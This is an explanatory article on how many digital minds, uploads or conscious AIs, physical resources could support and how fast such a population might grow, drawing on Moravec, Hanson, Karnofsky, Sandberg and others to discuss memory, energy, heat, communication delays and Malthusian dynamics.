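# Population limits in cyberspace: digital minds, scarcity and the number of minds that could exist

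## What does it mean to ask about overpopulation in cyberspace?

Cyberspace would be overpopulated if minds running on computers became so numerous that they ran short of what they need to live well. Nobody can yet make a working computer copy of a human mind, and it is an open question whether any AI system has a mind that matters morally. The question is therefore what would follow if such minds existed and could multiply as easily as software.

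Overpopulation in cyberspace would be a shortage of physical resources rather than of virtual space. Each inhabitant of a simulated world has to run on a physical machine, which takes up space, draws power and gives off heat. A million thinking inhabitants need roughly a million times the resources of one. Virtual land needs almost none, and a designer can add more by changing a few numbers, so the inhabitants could live as far apart as they liked.

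In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) pictured a market in which programs and transferred human minds sell their labour for the memory space and computing cycles they need to survive. Those who earn too little shrink, vanish or merge with others. Inhabitants have to pay for these resources even though Moravec reckoned that one solar system could hold more simulated cities than the visible universe has stars.

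The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagined minds with robot bodies 7 millimetres tall and thought billions of them could live comfortably in a single high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. Power and cooling matter more here than floor space. By his figures, each body would use about 16 watts, so a billion residents would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors.

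Both essays are transhumanist writing from the 1990s. Transhumanists hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The magazine *Extropy* printed Moravec's essay in 1993 and Hanson's in 1994. By July 1998, members of the related Extropians mailing list were arguing about copied minds under the heading *Re: overpopulation - more*. One message predicted that enough people would want a duplicate of themselves, if they could afford one, to revive the question of overpopulation.

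### The basic terms

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a brain or built as an AI. A bookkeeper who existed only as a program, answered email and joined video calls would be one if the program really had a mind.

An upload, also called a brain emulation or "em", is a digital mind made by modeling a particular person's brain in enough detail that the model behaves as the brain did. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as she knows the language it is written in. The *Digital People FAQ* on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, uses the example of a 1997 football video game with a crude simulation of the player Jerry Rice, which ran and caught the ball somewhat as he did. If the simulation were improved until it joked with its virtual children and filed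 its virtual taxes exactly as the real Rice would, it would be close to an upload.

Copying means writing the state of one mind into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at first and then diverge, like copies of a document edited by different people. A backup is a stored state that nobody is running, which can be loaded onto a new machine if the original is lost. The difference matters for crowding because a backup takes up only storage, while a running copy also needs processors and power.

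Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. A mind on hardware that ran it a thousand times faster than a brain would experience nearly three years in a single day. Running faster requires more hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expect speed to rise almost in proportion to spending at first, with further gains becoming more expensive near the limits of the technology. They treat buying speed as one way digital minds could get far more life out of a given sum than humans do. A digital population could therefore strain its resources without adding any minds, if all its existing members chose to run faster.

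Overpopulation in cyberspace would mean a shortage of elbow room, which is the computing power, memory, energy and closeness to others that a digital mind can use without taking them from another. People in a block of flats lose a little of this room when their films freeze because the whole building is streaming in the evening.

Closeness belongs on that list because it depends on the physical distance between computers, even though virtual neighbours can stand as near to each other as they please. Moravec explained that messages cannot travel faster than light, so the faster a mind thinks, the longer each message seems to take and the further apart fixed places seem to be. If a signal takes a tenth of a second to go out and come back, a mind running at a thousand times human speed waits a hundred subjective seconds for each reply. Two such minds could share a virtual kitchen but be unable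 to chat in it because their computers are on different continents. Only so much hardware fits near any one place, and adding virtual land doesn't make room for more.

### Malthus's argument, and how people have escaped it

In 1798 the English clergyman and economist Thomas Robert Malthus published the classic argument that a population will press against its means of living. The population of the United States had doubled in twenty-five years, and Malthus supposed that any unchecked population would keep doubling at that pace. He argued that the means of living grow more slowly, by a fixed amount in each period, so something must hold population down to what the land can feed. In the extract in the Modern History Sourcebook, he writes that even "a slight acquaintance with numbers" is enough to see the gap. If population and food both start at 1, and population doubles every twenty-five years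 while food grows by 1, then after two centuries population is 256 and food is 9.

Hunger and disease can check population growth, and so can low birth rates. Tom Vogl's *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition* (2026) gives western Europe as the standard case of a check on births. Late marriage and non-marriage held Swedish women to about 4.5 children each before modern times, while fertility in most populations outside Europe began its decline from six or more. Under either kind of check, better harvests eventually lead to more people, each about as poor as before. This is a Malthusian outcome, in which population has grown until the typical income is at the subsistence level. For a digital mind, the subsistence level is the income that just pays for the hardware, energy and upkeep it needs to keep running and working.

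Malthus's conclusion does not depend on his exact ratios, which are the weakest part of the case. It requires only that population can grow faster than the means of living, and that it does so whenever people have something to spare. Hanson made this point on the mailing list in 1998, saying that once the possible rate of growth is high enough, the outcome hardly depends on how high it is. The novelist Damien Broderick quoted the remark back to him in *Re: overpopulation - more* (1998).

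For most of history the argument described the world fairly well. Galor writes in *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth* that population growth offset growth in resources, so income per head barely changed. Output then began to grow faster than population. In a passage reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek (2023), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that England's population tripled between 1700 and 1860, and that real incomes rose when by the old logic they should have collapsed.

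According to Vogl, death rates in Sweden declined from around 1800 but births followed only late in the century, so the population swelled in between. Fertility then fell by 1.7 children per woman between 1900 and 1950, and by a further 0.7 by 2000. World population growth peaked at just over 2 percent a year in the 1960s, when people were talking about a "population bomb". The alarm faded as fertility fell and productivity rose.

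The poorer countries that had caused most of that alarm followed the same pattern. Chatterjee and Vogl (2018), in *Escaping Malthus*, found that fertility in the developing world had more than halved since the mid-century predictions of catastrophe, while living standards had more than doubled. In their survey data on 2.3 million women, births rose in good years and dipped in bad ones, as Malthus would have expected. Over the long run, however, economic growth came with fewer and later births.

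The current worry about the human population is that it will shrink. The United Nations (2024) expected it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A newer paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak at 2056, according to Aris (2026) in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

The escape may not be permanent. Hanson pointed out that a few centuries are only about a dozen generations, and that people who value very large families may eventually outbreed everyone else if they pass that preference on. Even so, human reproduction is slow. Malthus's doubling in twenty-five years is a little under 3 percent a year, and an economy can grow faster than that.

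### What copying changes

Digital minds would be quicker to produce than humans. A human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and about two decades of care and schooling. A copy starts out as an adult, with whatever training the original had. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer is a contract lawyer from its first minute. It needs a machine to run on and a client, but no parent has to spend years raising it.

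The number of digital minds would then grow about as fast as factories could build hardware. Shulman and Bostrom observe that exact copying is among the most basic features of software, given hardware to run it on, and that population changes that take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Hanson concluded that the main limits on reproduction would become economic and political, namely who would pay for copies and who would try to stop them. He expected a population explosion with falling wages.

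The fall in human birth rates is not much comfort either. Vogl attributes it to changing economic constraints, evolving institutions and the spread of new ideas and technologies. Many of those constraints concern the cost of raising children, which copying avoids. Hanson admitted that it is hard to predict how much uploads would want copies of themselves. Perhaps most would dislike the idea, but a few eager copiers with money could still fill the available machines quickly. Among humans, a reluctant majority keeps growth down for generations because the eager minority can only have babies so fast. Digital minds also would not always get to decide whether they were copied. The *Digital People FAQ* warns of a world in which whoever owns a server may run anything on it, including other people's copies.

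Broderick objected in 1998 that copying would affect the world very differently if it needed an expensive supercomputer than if it needed a good home PC. In *Racing toward the spike*, Broderick (2004) wrote that the speed of settlement in cyberspace would depend on the cost of moving people there and sustaining them, with storage and running time far cheaper by then but "not entirely free". He and Hanson were partly addressing different questions. Hanson's claim concerns where unchecked copying eventually leads, which the price of a machine does little to change. But the price greatly affects how long it takes to get there and who can afford to make copies in the meantime.

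### Finite, soon, and forbidden

People who argue about digital overpopulation often treat three separate questions as one: whether resources are finite, whether population growth would soon reach the limit, and whether anyone should restrict that growth.

Whether cyberspace has a population limit is a question of physics. On the Extropians list in 2002, Eugene Leitl held that the matter and energy of the local solar system set the hard limits. Samantha Atkins (2002), in *Re: Uploading*, answered that people might once again find new resources beyond limits they had thought hard. Even if Leitl was right, a digital population could stay below its limit for a very long time, or never reach it. When it would reach the limit depends on how fast factories can make hardware and on who wants to fill that hardware with minds.

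Even if the limit is near, it doesn't follow that anyone should restrict copying. A cyberspace crowded with minds glad to be alive might be good, and on some views in population ethics it would be better than a less crowded one. Restrictions can also be justified far from the limit, for example if someone makes a thousand copies to torment them while nearly all the world's hardware is idle.

### The assumption that digital minds matter

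That last example works only if a copy can suffer. The argument about overpopulation depends on the assumption that some digital minds would be conscious or have interests that count for some other reason. Shulman and Bostrom state this assumption openly. They add that some accounts of moral status do not require consciousness, so a mind that has its own goals but is not conscious might qualify.

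Karnofsky defends the assumption for uploads with a thought experiment. Each neuron in a person's brain is replaced, one at a time, with an electronic device that sends exactly the same signals, until none of the original tissue is left. The person's behaviour never changes. Karnofsky argues that the person therefore never notices experience fading, because noticing would eventually affect something they said or did. He concludes that the result is a conscious mind made of electronics, which could just as well run on a computer.

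The disputed step is the inference from "never notices" to "nothing is lost". Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue can accept that behaviour would stay the same and reply that the electronic brain would go on reporting feelings it no longer has. No test of behaviour could decide between the two views, since both predict the same behaviour. Karnofsky believes his view is fairly common among philosophers of mind, though not universal. The thought experiment also gives less reason to think that AI systems built from scratch have experiences, since they may produce the same words as a person by quite different means.

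If the sceptics are right that digital people would not be conscious, much of the economics would still apply. Karnofsky notes that such people could still be hugely productive and numerous, and could determine what life was like for biological humans. Those humans might be short of energy and land, but crowding could not make the digital people's lives better or worse.

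## How many digital minds could the available matter and energy support?

Digital minds need memory, processors, energy, a way to remove heat and, if they want to interact with one another, hardware that is close together. A surplus of one of these does not make up for a shortage of another, so the population can grow only until the first of them runs out.

Goff, in *Theoretical Limits to Growth*, calls this reasoning Liebig's law of the minimum, after the chemist who popularised it in 1840. He notes that estimates of how many humans the Earth could support differ widely, partly because researchers have picked different scarce resources. He also cites a warning from Joel Cohen, who studies human populations, that people adapt when a resource may run short. Digital minds would have unusual freedom to adapt, because they could save energy by using more memory or by thinking more slowly.

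### Memory

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimated that storing the equivalent of a human brain would take fewer than 10^15 bits, which would fit on a handful of today's largest hard drives. He allowed a thousand times as much for a simulated body and its surroundings, which brings each inhabitant to 10^18 bits and a city of a million to 10^24.

Moravec put the number of atoms in the solar system at about 10^56. If every 100 atoms stored one bit, they would hold 10^54 bits, enough for 10^30 simulated cities with 10^36 inhabitants in total. The same calculation gives 10^41 cities for a galaxy and 10^51 for the visible universe. Moravec considered these estimates cautious, since the physicist Jacob Bekenstein had calculated that the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could hold about a megabyte.

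Almost all of each inhabitant's allowance goes to simulating a body and its surroundings, in enough detail to include working fingertips and the contents of kitchen cupboards. Minds without a simulated body or surroundings would need a thousandth of the space. Moravec expected economic pressure to push uploads to give these up, because simulating a body would slow them down in competition with leaner programs.

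Moravec's assumption about the available atoms is weaker. Collins (2011), in *Ultimate population limits*, gives the Sun alone about 10^57 atoms, so Moravec's total was ten times too low. But the Sun has more than 99 percent of the solar system's mass, and a population that took it apart for memory would destroy its own source of power. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, they could store 10^30 inhabitants along with their bodies and surroundings, which is a millionth of Moravec's figure but still about 10^20 times the present human population.

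All of these are counts of stored minds, and running them takes power as well.

### Energy

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and a human brain uses about 20. If digital minds needed as much power as brains do, the Sun's whole output could run about 2 × 10^25 of them at once. Moravec's 10^36 inhabitants would have to take turns, and with equal shares each would run for one second about every 1,700 years.

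To catch all that light, engineers would have to surround the Sun with a shell or swarm of collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would require roughly the Earth's mass in material. Humans have so far put about a tenth of a square kilometre of solar panels into orbit.

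Computers might eventually need much less power than brains. The physical minimum comes from a principle that Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, and the lost distinction has to reappear as disorder somewhere else, usually as heat. This takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased.

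Suppose a mind needs 10^15 operations a second and each operation erases one bit. At Landauer's limit it would run on about 3 millionths of a watt, and the Sun could power about 10^32 such minds. Two astronomical papers support the arithmetic. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) estimates that a Dyson sphere near room temperature could perform at most about 10^47 erasures a second, and *Dyson Spheres* (2020) also gives about 10^47 operations. Wright later noted that the 2020 calculation had left out a factor of 4/3, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

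With energy use that low, memory could become the scarce resource. An Earth's worth of atoms would store 10^30 inhabitants with their bodies and surroundings, a hundred times fewer than the Sun could then power. To reach the number the Sun could power, the population would need more matter, denser storage or less detailed surroundings.

### How much computing a mind needs

The figure of 10^15 operations a second is at the low end of the estimates, and is about what a very simple model of the brain would need. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a model that treats each neuron as a leaky container of charge that fires when the charge passes a threshold. Simulating one such neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons would take roughly 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 operations a second, not counting any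 extra operations for the connections between them. More detailed models, which track the chemistry of the cell membrane, can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond for each neuron.

Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful copy would need. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as a central unsolved question and list hormones, non-neuronal cells and individual proteins among the things that might matter. They cite an influential 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose estimates range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail.

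Other recent figures are near the bottom of that range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) uses 10^15 as a benchmark, following the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses a central value of 10^16 and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18. These figures mostly estimate how much computing the brain does. Copying a particular person might take much more, and an AI designed from scratch might need less.

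The table shows how this changes the number of minds that the Sun's whole output could run at once. The rows for Landauer's limit assume room temperature and one erased bit per operation.

| Hardware | Operations a second per mind | Power per mind | Minds running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's chips | 10^16 | 10 kilowatts | 4 × 10^22 |
| As efficient as a brain | Any | 20 watts | 2 × 10^25 |
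| At Landauer's limit | 10^15 | 3 microwatts | 10^32 |
| At Landauer's limit | 10^18 | 3 milliwatts | 10^29 |
| At Landauer's limit | 10^22 | 29 watts | 10^25 |
| At Landauer's limit | 10^30 | 3 gigawatts | 10^17 |

Even assuming that each operation erases only one bit is generous. As Sharma points out, a single floating-point operation (one step of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) involves many bit changes. If each operation erased a thousand bits, the numbers in all four of those rows would be a thousand times smaller.

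The estimate in the brain-like row is more reliable than the others because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts operations. Brains already run on 20 watts. If an emulation needed more than about 7 × 10^21 irreversible operations a second, it would use more power than the brain it copied, even on perfect hardware at room temperature. That would be a good reason to build components that behave like neurons instead of simulating each molecule. So 10^25 minds is a reasonable guess for a very advanced civilisation around one star. Reaching 10^32 would require minds that need little computation and hardware that is nearly perfect, and there is little evidence that either is possible.

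### Today's machines

Present hardware is far from any of this. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency figure reported by Sharma. The agency projects that their use will more than double by 2030. The world's eight billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts.

Sharma takes 10^12 operations per joule as a working figure for today's AI chips. Manufacturers advertise higher figures, but real machines also use energy for cooling and moving data. At that efficiency, matching the operations of one brain takes about 10 kilowatts, or 500 times what the brain uses. If all the world's data centres did nothing else, they could match the computing power of about five million brains. All the energy humanity uses could power the equivalent of about two billion, give or take a factor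 of ten. Sharma uses these brain-equivalents to measure computing power and doesn't claim that this much silicon would amount to a mind.

A detailed emulation would use much more energy. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a biophysically detailed model of a human brain to need an exascale computer, one that does at least 10^18 operations a second, to run in real time. El Capitan, an exascale supercomputer in California, does about 5.9 × 10^10 high-precision operations per joule by Sharma's figures. At that efficiency, one emulation would draw about 17 megawatts, and the power that all data centres used in 2024 would run fewer than 3,000 emulations.

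Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data about real brains a more fundamental obstacle to brain simulation than any hardware limit. Among the hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains, they rank memory capacity and the rate at which data can move between chips ahead of processing power at present. A brain is densely connected, so a computer that spreads it over thousands of chips spends much of its time passing messages between them. Physical closeness between chips can therefore be scarce even when they run only one mind.

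Shiller doubts that computing power will be the main limit on the number of digital minds before 2050. He expects people's interest in and comfort with such systems to matter more. But his definition of a digital mind is looser than the one used here. It covers AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, whether or not they feel anything, and such systems may need far less hardware than a copy of a person.

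With better hardware, a digital humanity could run on a small area of solar panels. On the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sandberg described a calculation that panels over part of the Sahara could run all of humanity as uploads indefinitely. He assumed experimental computers that use tiny traps for electrons. Even if each upload used 20 watts, as a brain does, eight billion would need only 160 gigawatts. If desert panels averaged 50 watts per square metre, a square about 57 kilometres on a side would supply that. Sandberg doubted that the arrangement would last, because someone would eventually want to explore space.

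### Getting rid of heat

Processors turn the electricity they use into heat. A planet has to get hotter to lose more heat to space, so only so much computing can run on it before it becomes too hot to live on.

Goff describes estimates of this limit for human bodies, which give off about 100 watts each. In 2006, Badescu and Cathcart calculated that the Earth could get rid of the body heat of 0.3 to 1.7 quadrillion people. The physicist John Fremlin had reached 60 quadrillion in 1964, but only by assuming that the planet's outer surface would be sealed and the heat pumped out. Neither estimate allows for heat from machinery.

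The same heat budget would allow about five times as many digital minds as human bodies if each mind used 20 watts. With today's chips, at 10 kilowatts each, it would allow only a hundredth as many minds as bodies, or between 3 and 17 trillion minds. Until hardware becomes much more efficient, replacing people with uploads would make the heat problem worse.

Waste heat would limit a steadily growing economy even without digital minds. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) find that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grew by about 1 percent a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. This holds whether the energy comes from a star or from the planet itself, so switching to clean energy would not avoid the limit. Digital minds might tolerate a hotter planet than humans could, in which case Earth would need a heat limit mainly to protect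 people and animals with biological bodies.

A computer built around a star has more room to shed heat, so it can run colder and use less energy for each computation. Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 30 kelvin can erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300. However, a Dyson sphere has to radiate away all the power it takes in, and the heat that each square metre gives off falls with the fourth power of the temperature. To do ten times as much computing by running at a tenth of the temperature, the sphere would need 10,000 times the area, and so a hundred times the radius.

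Whether a large, cold sphere would be worth building depends on whether a digital civilisation would run short of starlight or building material first. In 2020, Wright found that size is a great advantage if the aim is to get as much computing as possible from a star. In 2023, he found that very small, hot spheres are generally the best use of a given mass. He also found little or no benefit in a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells in which each runs on the waste heat of the one inside it.

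### Reversible computing and a colder universe

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computation that erases nothing has no minimum energy requirement. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) explains how any computation could work this way. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, saves a copy of its answer and then reverses its steps until it is back where it started, so it never has to erase the intermediate results.

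This method still uses some energy. The machine needs blank memory to keep anything new, and it has to correct the errors that heat and quantum effects introduce. A mind that keeps learning will need fresh memory or will have to forget things, and either way some erasures will use energy. The intermediate results also take up storage while the computation runs, so the method saves energy partly by using more memory.

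Speed also takes energy. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, point out that driving a reversible computer forward at a finite rate causes something like friction. The energy lost in each step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. If friction were the only use of energy, a mind running at a tenth of the speed would use a tenth as much energy per step and take a tenth as many steps per second, so it would need a hundredth of the power. A hundred slow minds could then run on the power of one fast mind and do ten times as much thinking in total, but they would need a hundred times the hardware.

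Sandberg and colleagues proposed waiting as another way to save energy. The faint radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at about 3 kelvin today, but as the universe expands, it will cool to about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin over the next 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it is now. They suggested this as a reason why humans see no aliens, who might be dormant until the universe is cold enough to compute efficiently. Biologists call dormancy through a hot season aestivation.

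Little of the 10^30 would be usable in practice. By the paper's figures, a computer the size of a cluster of galaxies running near the lowest temperature would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after erasing each bit. The paper's more realistic version runs at 10^-8 kelvin, which the universe will reach in about 270 billion years. At that temperature, each joule would still support some 300 million times as much computation as at 3 kelvin.

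Bennett and colleagues reject the argument for waiting because, in their view, it assumes that a computer can get rid of its disorder only by dumping heat into the background radiation. The present universe has plenty of other places to put it. Wherever one body is hotter than another, a perfectly efficient engine can run on the difference and use the work to clear memory, moving the disorder into the cooler body. The number of bits it can clear depends on how far the two bodies are from a common temperature, not on the temperature of outer space. A civilisation could do this now without losing anything later. It would have a reason to wait only once it controlled all the matter it could reach and had evened out every temperature difference.

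The reply removes most of the reason to wait, but only for a civilisation that manages its heat with extraordinary care. Bennett and colleagues accept that a civilisation gives up the later bonus if it lets heat escape into the background too early. A Dyson sphere that radiates into space does this, so the 10^32 minds in the earlier estimate would give up that bonus.

Waiting also does little to increase the number of minds alive at one time. In the more realistic version, a whole supercluster of galaxies runs on about 10^10 watts, roughly the output of a large power station. At 10^-8 kelvin, that allows about 10^41 erasures a second, enough for 10^26 minds if each uses 10^15 erasures a second. A single star could power a million times as many today at Landauer's limit. The benefit of waiting is that the population would last more than 10^44 years, which matters more for totals over the whole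 future than for crowding.

### Closeness

A growing population would run into communication delays much sooner. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel around the Earth's surface to the far side, which a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as over a minute.

Suppose a mind wants its friends to be able to answer within a fifth of a second of its own time. At human speed, the friends' computers can be up to 30,000 kilometres away, so they can be anywhere on Earth. At 1,000 times human speed, they must be within 30 kilometres, a circle that covers about one part in 180,000 of the Earth's surface. At a million times human speed, they must be within 30 metres, so they would all have to fit in a large building. The reachable region shrinks even faster in open space, where making minds 1,000 times faster leaves only a billionth of the volume within reach.

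Hardware near the middle of a busy cluster would be valuable because, like a flat in the centre of a city, it would be close to many others. This would be true even if there were plenty of unused rock elsewhere in the solar system. Smaller hardware would help by fitting more minds within the same distance of each other. Running the minds more slowly would also help, if everyone agreed to it, because signal delays would seem shorter to them.

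Communication delay limits the size of a community more than the number of minds, because distance would matter less to minds that kept to themselves. A message takes about 17 minutes to cross a Dyson sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, which a mind running at 1,000 times human speed would experience as eleven and a half days. A population that had to agree on everything before acting would be very slow at that scale. Sandberg and colleagues observe that a civilisation with local aims, such as producing happiness wherever it is, could run much faster than one whose parts must all stay synchronised.

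Hanson's tiny uploads illustrate the trade-off between closeness and heat. He imagined running a brain model that needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory at ordinary speed on molecule-sized mechanical computers of a kind that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. A body 7 millimetres tall is about 1/260 the height of a person and can move its limbs about 260 times as fast. Hanson estimated that a brain fast enough to keep up with this body would fit inside its head and use 16 watts. For the same amount of thinking, it would use about 1/300 as much energy as a human brain, but still some 20,000 times Landauer's limit.

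Such uploads would have good reason to live in one building. At their speed, a signal to the other side of the Earth would seem to take 17 seconds, while one from the top of a 300-metre tower to the bottom would seem instant. A billion of their bodies, packed together, would fit in a cube 7 metres on a side, so Hanson's high-rise could easily hold billions.

Power and cooling would be harder to provide. He imagined uploads that would glow in the air like Tinkerbell or live underwater to keep cool, and noted that larger, slower bodies with reversible computers could run much cooler. A billion of the small uploads would give off 16 gigawatts of heat. If the cooling water warmed by 20 degrees, the building would need about 190 cubic metres of it a second, roughly three times the average flow of the Thames at London.

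## How fast could a digital population grow?

Copying a digital mind would take a few hours at most. By Moravec's estimate, a human brain holds fewer than 10^15 bits, which a 100-gigabit network link can carry in under three hours. If every mind had such a link and an empty machine at the other end, eight billion minds could multiply in about six days to 2 × 10^25, the number the Sun could power at 20 watts each. In practice, the population could grow only as fast as people paid for and built the chips, power stations and robots.

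In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky writes that making more computers takes raw materials (mostly metal), research, manufacturing and energy, and he thinks digital people could provide nearly all of it themselves. They could design chips and solar panels from virtual offices and direct robots to do the mining and assembly. The new computers would run more digital people, who would then build still more computers. The world economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and Karnofsky argues that with copyable workers it could double every year or even every month until it reached its limits.

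How long each doubling takes would depend on the slowest step in that loop. Designers who ran at a thousand times human speed could finish a year's work in less than a day, but they couldn't make concrete set or silicon crystals grow a thousand times faster. No industry today can reproduce its own mines, factories and power plants without human workers, so a one-month doubling time is a guess about machines that nobody has built.

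Cost could also slow growth. On today's chips, a mind that needed 10^15 operations a second would draw about 1 kilowatt. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost about $1,750 a year. A mind that needed ten times as many operations would cost ten times as much to power. A company might pay either amount for a copy of its best engineer, but fewer people would pay that much for a copy of themselves as a companion.

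### The arithmetic of doubling

Going from 8 billion minds to 2 × 10^25 means multiplying the population by 2.5 × 10^15, which takes about 51 doublings.

| Growth rate | Time per doubling | Time to reach 2 × 10^25 minds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | About 3,600 years |
| Malthus's rate | 25 years | About 1,300 years |
| One doubling a year | 1 year | 51 years |
| One doubling a month | 1 month | A little over 4 years |

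A higher population limit would take surprisingly little extra time to reach. Near-perfect hardware might let the Sun power 10^32 minds, five million times as many, but a population that doubled every year would need only 22 more years to get there. Similarly, an error of a factor of a thousand in the last section's estimates would change the date when the population reaches its limit by only about ten doubling times.

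Fast growth would also give little warning. A population that doubled every year would be using only about a thousandth of the available sunlight ten years before it reached its limit, so crowding could still seem like a distant problem.

Energy use growing at today's rates would also reach the limit, though more slowly. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) cites calculations by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed energy use would grow by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold each century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land within 350 years. Humanity would need the Sun's whole output within 1,350 years, and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Fusion power would not help, since after about 1,400 years the reactors would have to produce more power than the Sun.

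Growth might slow long before then. Vinding points out that the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s, but by only about 3 percent after it had doubled three more times. He thinks the fastest growth in history may be behind us. Hanson looked at a longer period, in which growth occasionally jumped to a much faster rate, and predicted another jump, after which the economy would double every week or two. At one doubling every 15 days, the 51 doublings would take just over two years.

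Neither forecast is strong evidence about digital minds. Hanson extrapolates from only a few jumps, and the slowdown Vinding describes happened in an economy whose workers take two decades to raise. If copying removed that delay, we could infer little from the slowdown about what came next, but if robots still needed human technicians, growth might continue at the old pace for a long time.

### Why settling space would not keep up

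A digital population that filled the solar system could send ships to other stars. Karnofsky expects settling space to be much easier for digital people than for humans, since they could live anywhere a computer can run. But no ship can travel faster than light, so after t years the settlers can occupy at most a sphere t light years in radius.

The volume of that sphere is proportional to t³, so its annual growth rate is 3/t. That is 3 percent after 100 years, 1 percent after 300 and 0.3 percent after 1,000. To double the volume, the settlers have to extend the radius by 26 percent, which takes 260 years if they have already been travelling for 1,000 years, and 2,600 years if they have been travelling for 10,000.

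A population that grows exponentially must eventually outgrow its territory, because its percentage growth rate never falls. At 1 percent a year, the average room per mind increases for the first 300 years and then shrinks. By year 10,000, each cubic light year would hold more than 10^37 times as many minds as in year 300.

How soon this leads to a shortage depends on the growth rate. Suppose a population already uses all the Sun's power and doubles every year. The nearest Sun-like stars are in the Alpha Centauri system, about 4.4 light years away. By the time ships travelling at the speed of light arrived, the population would need the power of about twenty Suns, and Alpha Centauri would add roughly two.

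Growing at 1 percent a year, the same population would have plenty of room for centuries. If every star were as bright as the Sun, and stars were as common everywhere as they are nearby, it would run short after about 1,900 years. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, and they become sparser above and below the galaxy's disc, so the shortage would come sooner.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, make a similar argument about economic growth. If an economy grew by 2 percent a year for the next 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the Milky Way, it would become 10^860 times its present size. They ask whether the galaxy could contain that much value, and try increasingly absurd ways of fitting it in.

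Turning the whole galaxy into plutonium, valued at its 2007 price, would amount to growth of only 0.075 percent a year. Turning it into human beings, with nothing set aside for air or food, would give 4 × 10^40 people. If each person produced a million dollars of value a year from the start, growth would be 0.08 percent a year. If each produced 10^100 dollars a year, it would be 0.3 percent, and settling the galaxy faster, in 60,000 years, would raise that to about 0.5 percent. Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that Hanson's uploads could produce more because they are smaller and faster than humans, but the matter available to them would still grow no faster than the cube of elapsed time.

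Each additional digital mind needs hardware, so a growing population needs more matter. This is true even if an economy could create more value without more matter because people learned to enjoy the same things more. Hanson estimates that the galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms. If the human population grew by 2 percent a year for 100,000 years, each atom would have to support about 10^800 people.

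These limits rest on well-tested physical laws. Earlier predictions of limits relied on guesses about food and minerals, and failed because people found new resources or used old ones better. Vinding does not completely rule out faster-than-light travel or access to other universes, which could loosen the limits, but he adds that unknown physics could also make the true limits tighter.

### Estimates from demand and chip supply

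Forecasts for this century depend more on what people will want to build than on how many minds could exist. Shiller's estimate from December 2025 counts AI systems with certain observable traits: goals of their own, a stable personality, flexible intelligence, and the ability to perceive and act in their surroundings and to learn and grow. A virtual friend that remembers events in a user's life and has firm opinions about them would score highly, unlike a program that only writes invoices.

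To estimate demand, Shiller considered more than a dozen possible uses, including companions, robot pets, employees, military drones and inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each, a computer model drew random values for when a workable product would appear, how many people might want one, how quickly sales would spread, where they would level off and what share of the products would count as minds. In half of the robot pet runs, nobody ever developed a good one.

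The median results add up to about 5 million digital minds in 2030, 250 million in 2035 and 1.3 billion in 2050. The averages add up to 12 billion in 2050. The difference between the two 2050 totals comes largely from virtual employees and researchers. Shiller thinks companies may well build these as impersonal tools, which would not count as digital minds, but there could be billions of them if they had the relevant traits.

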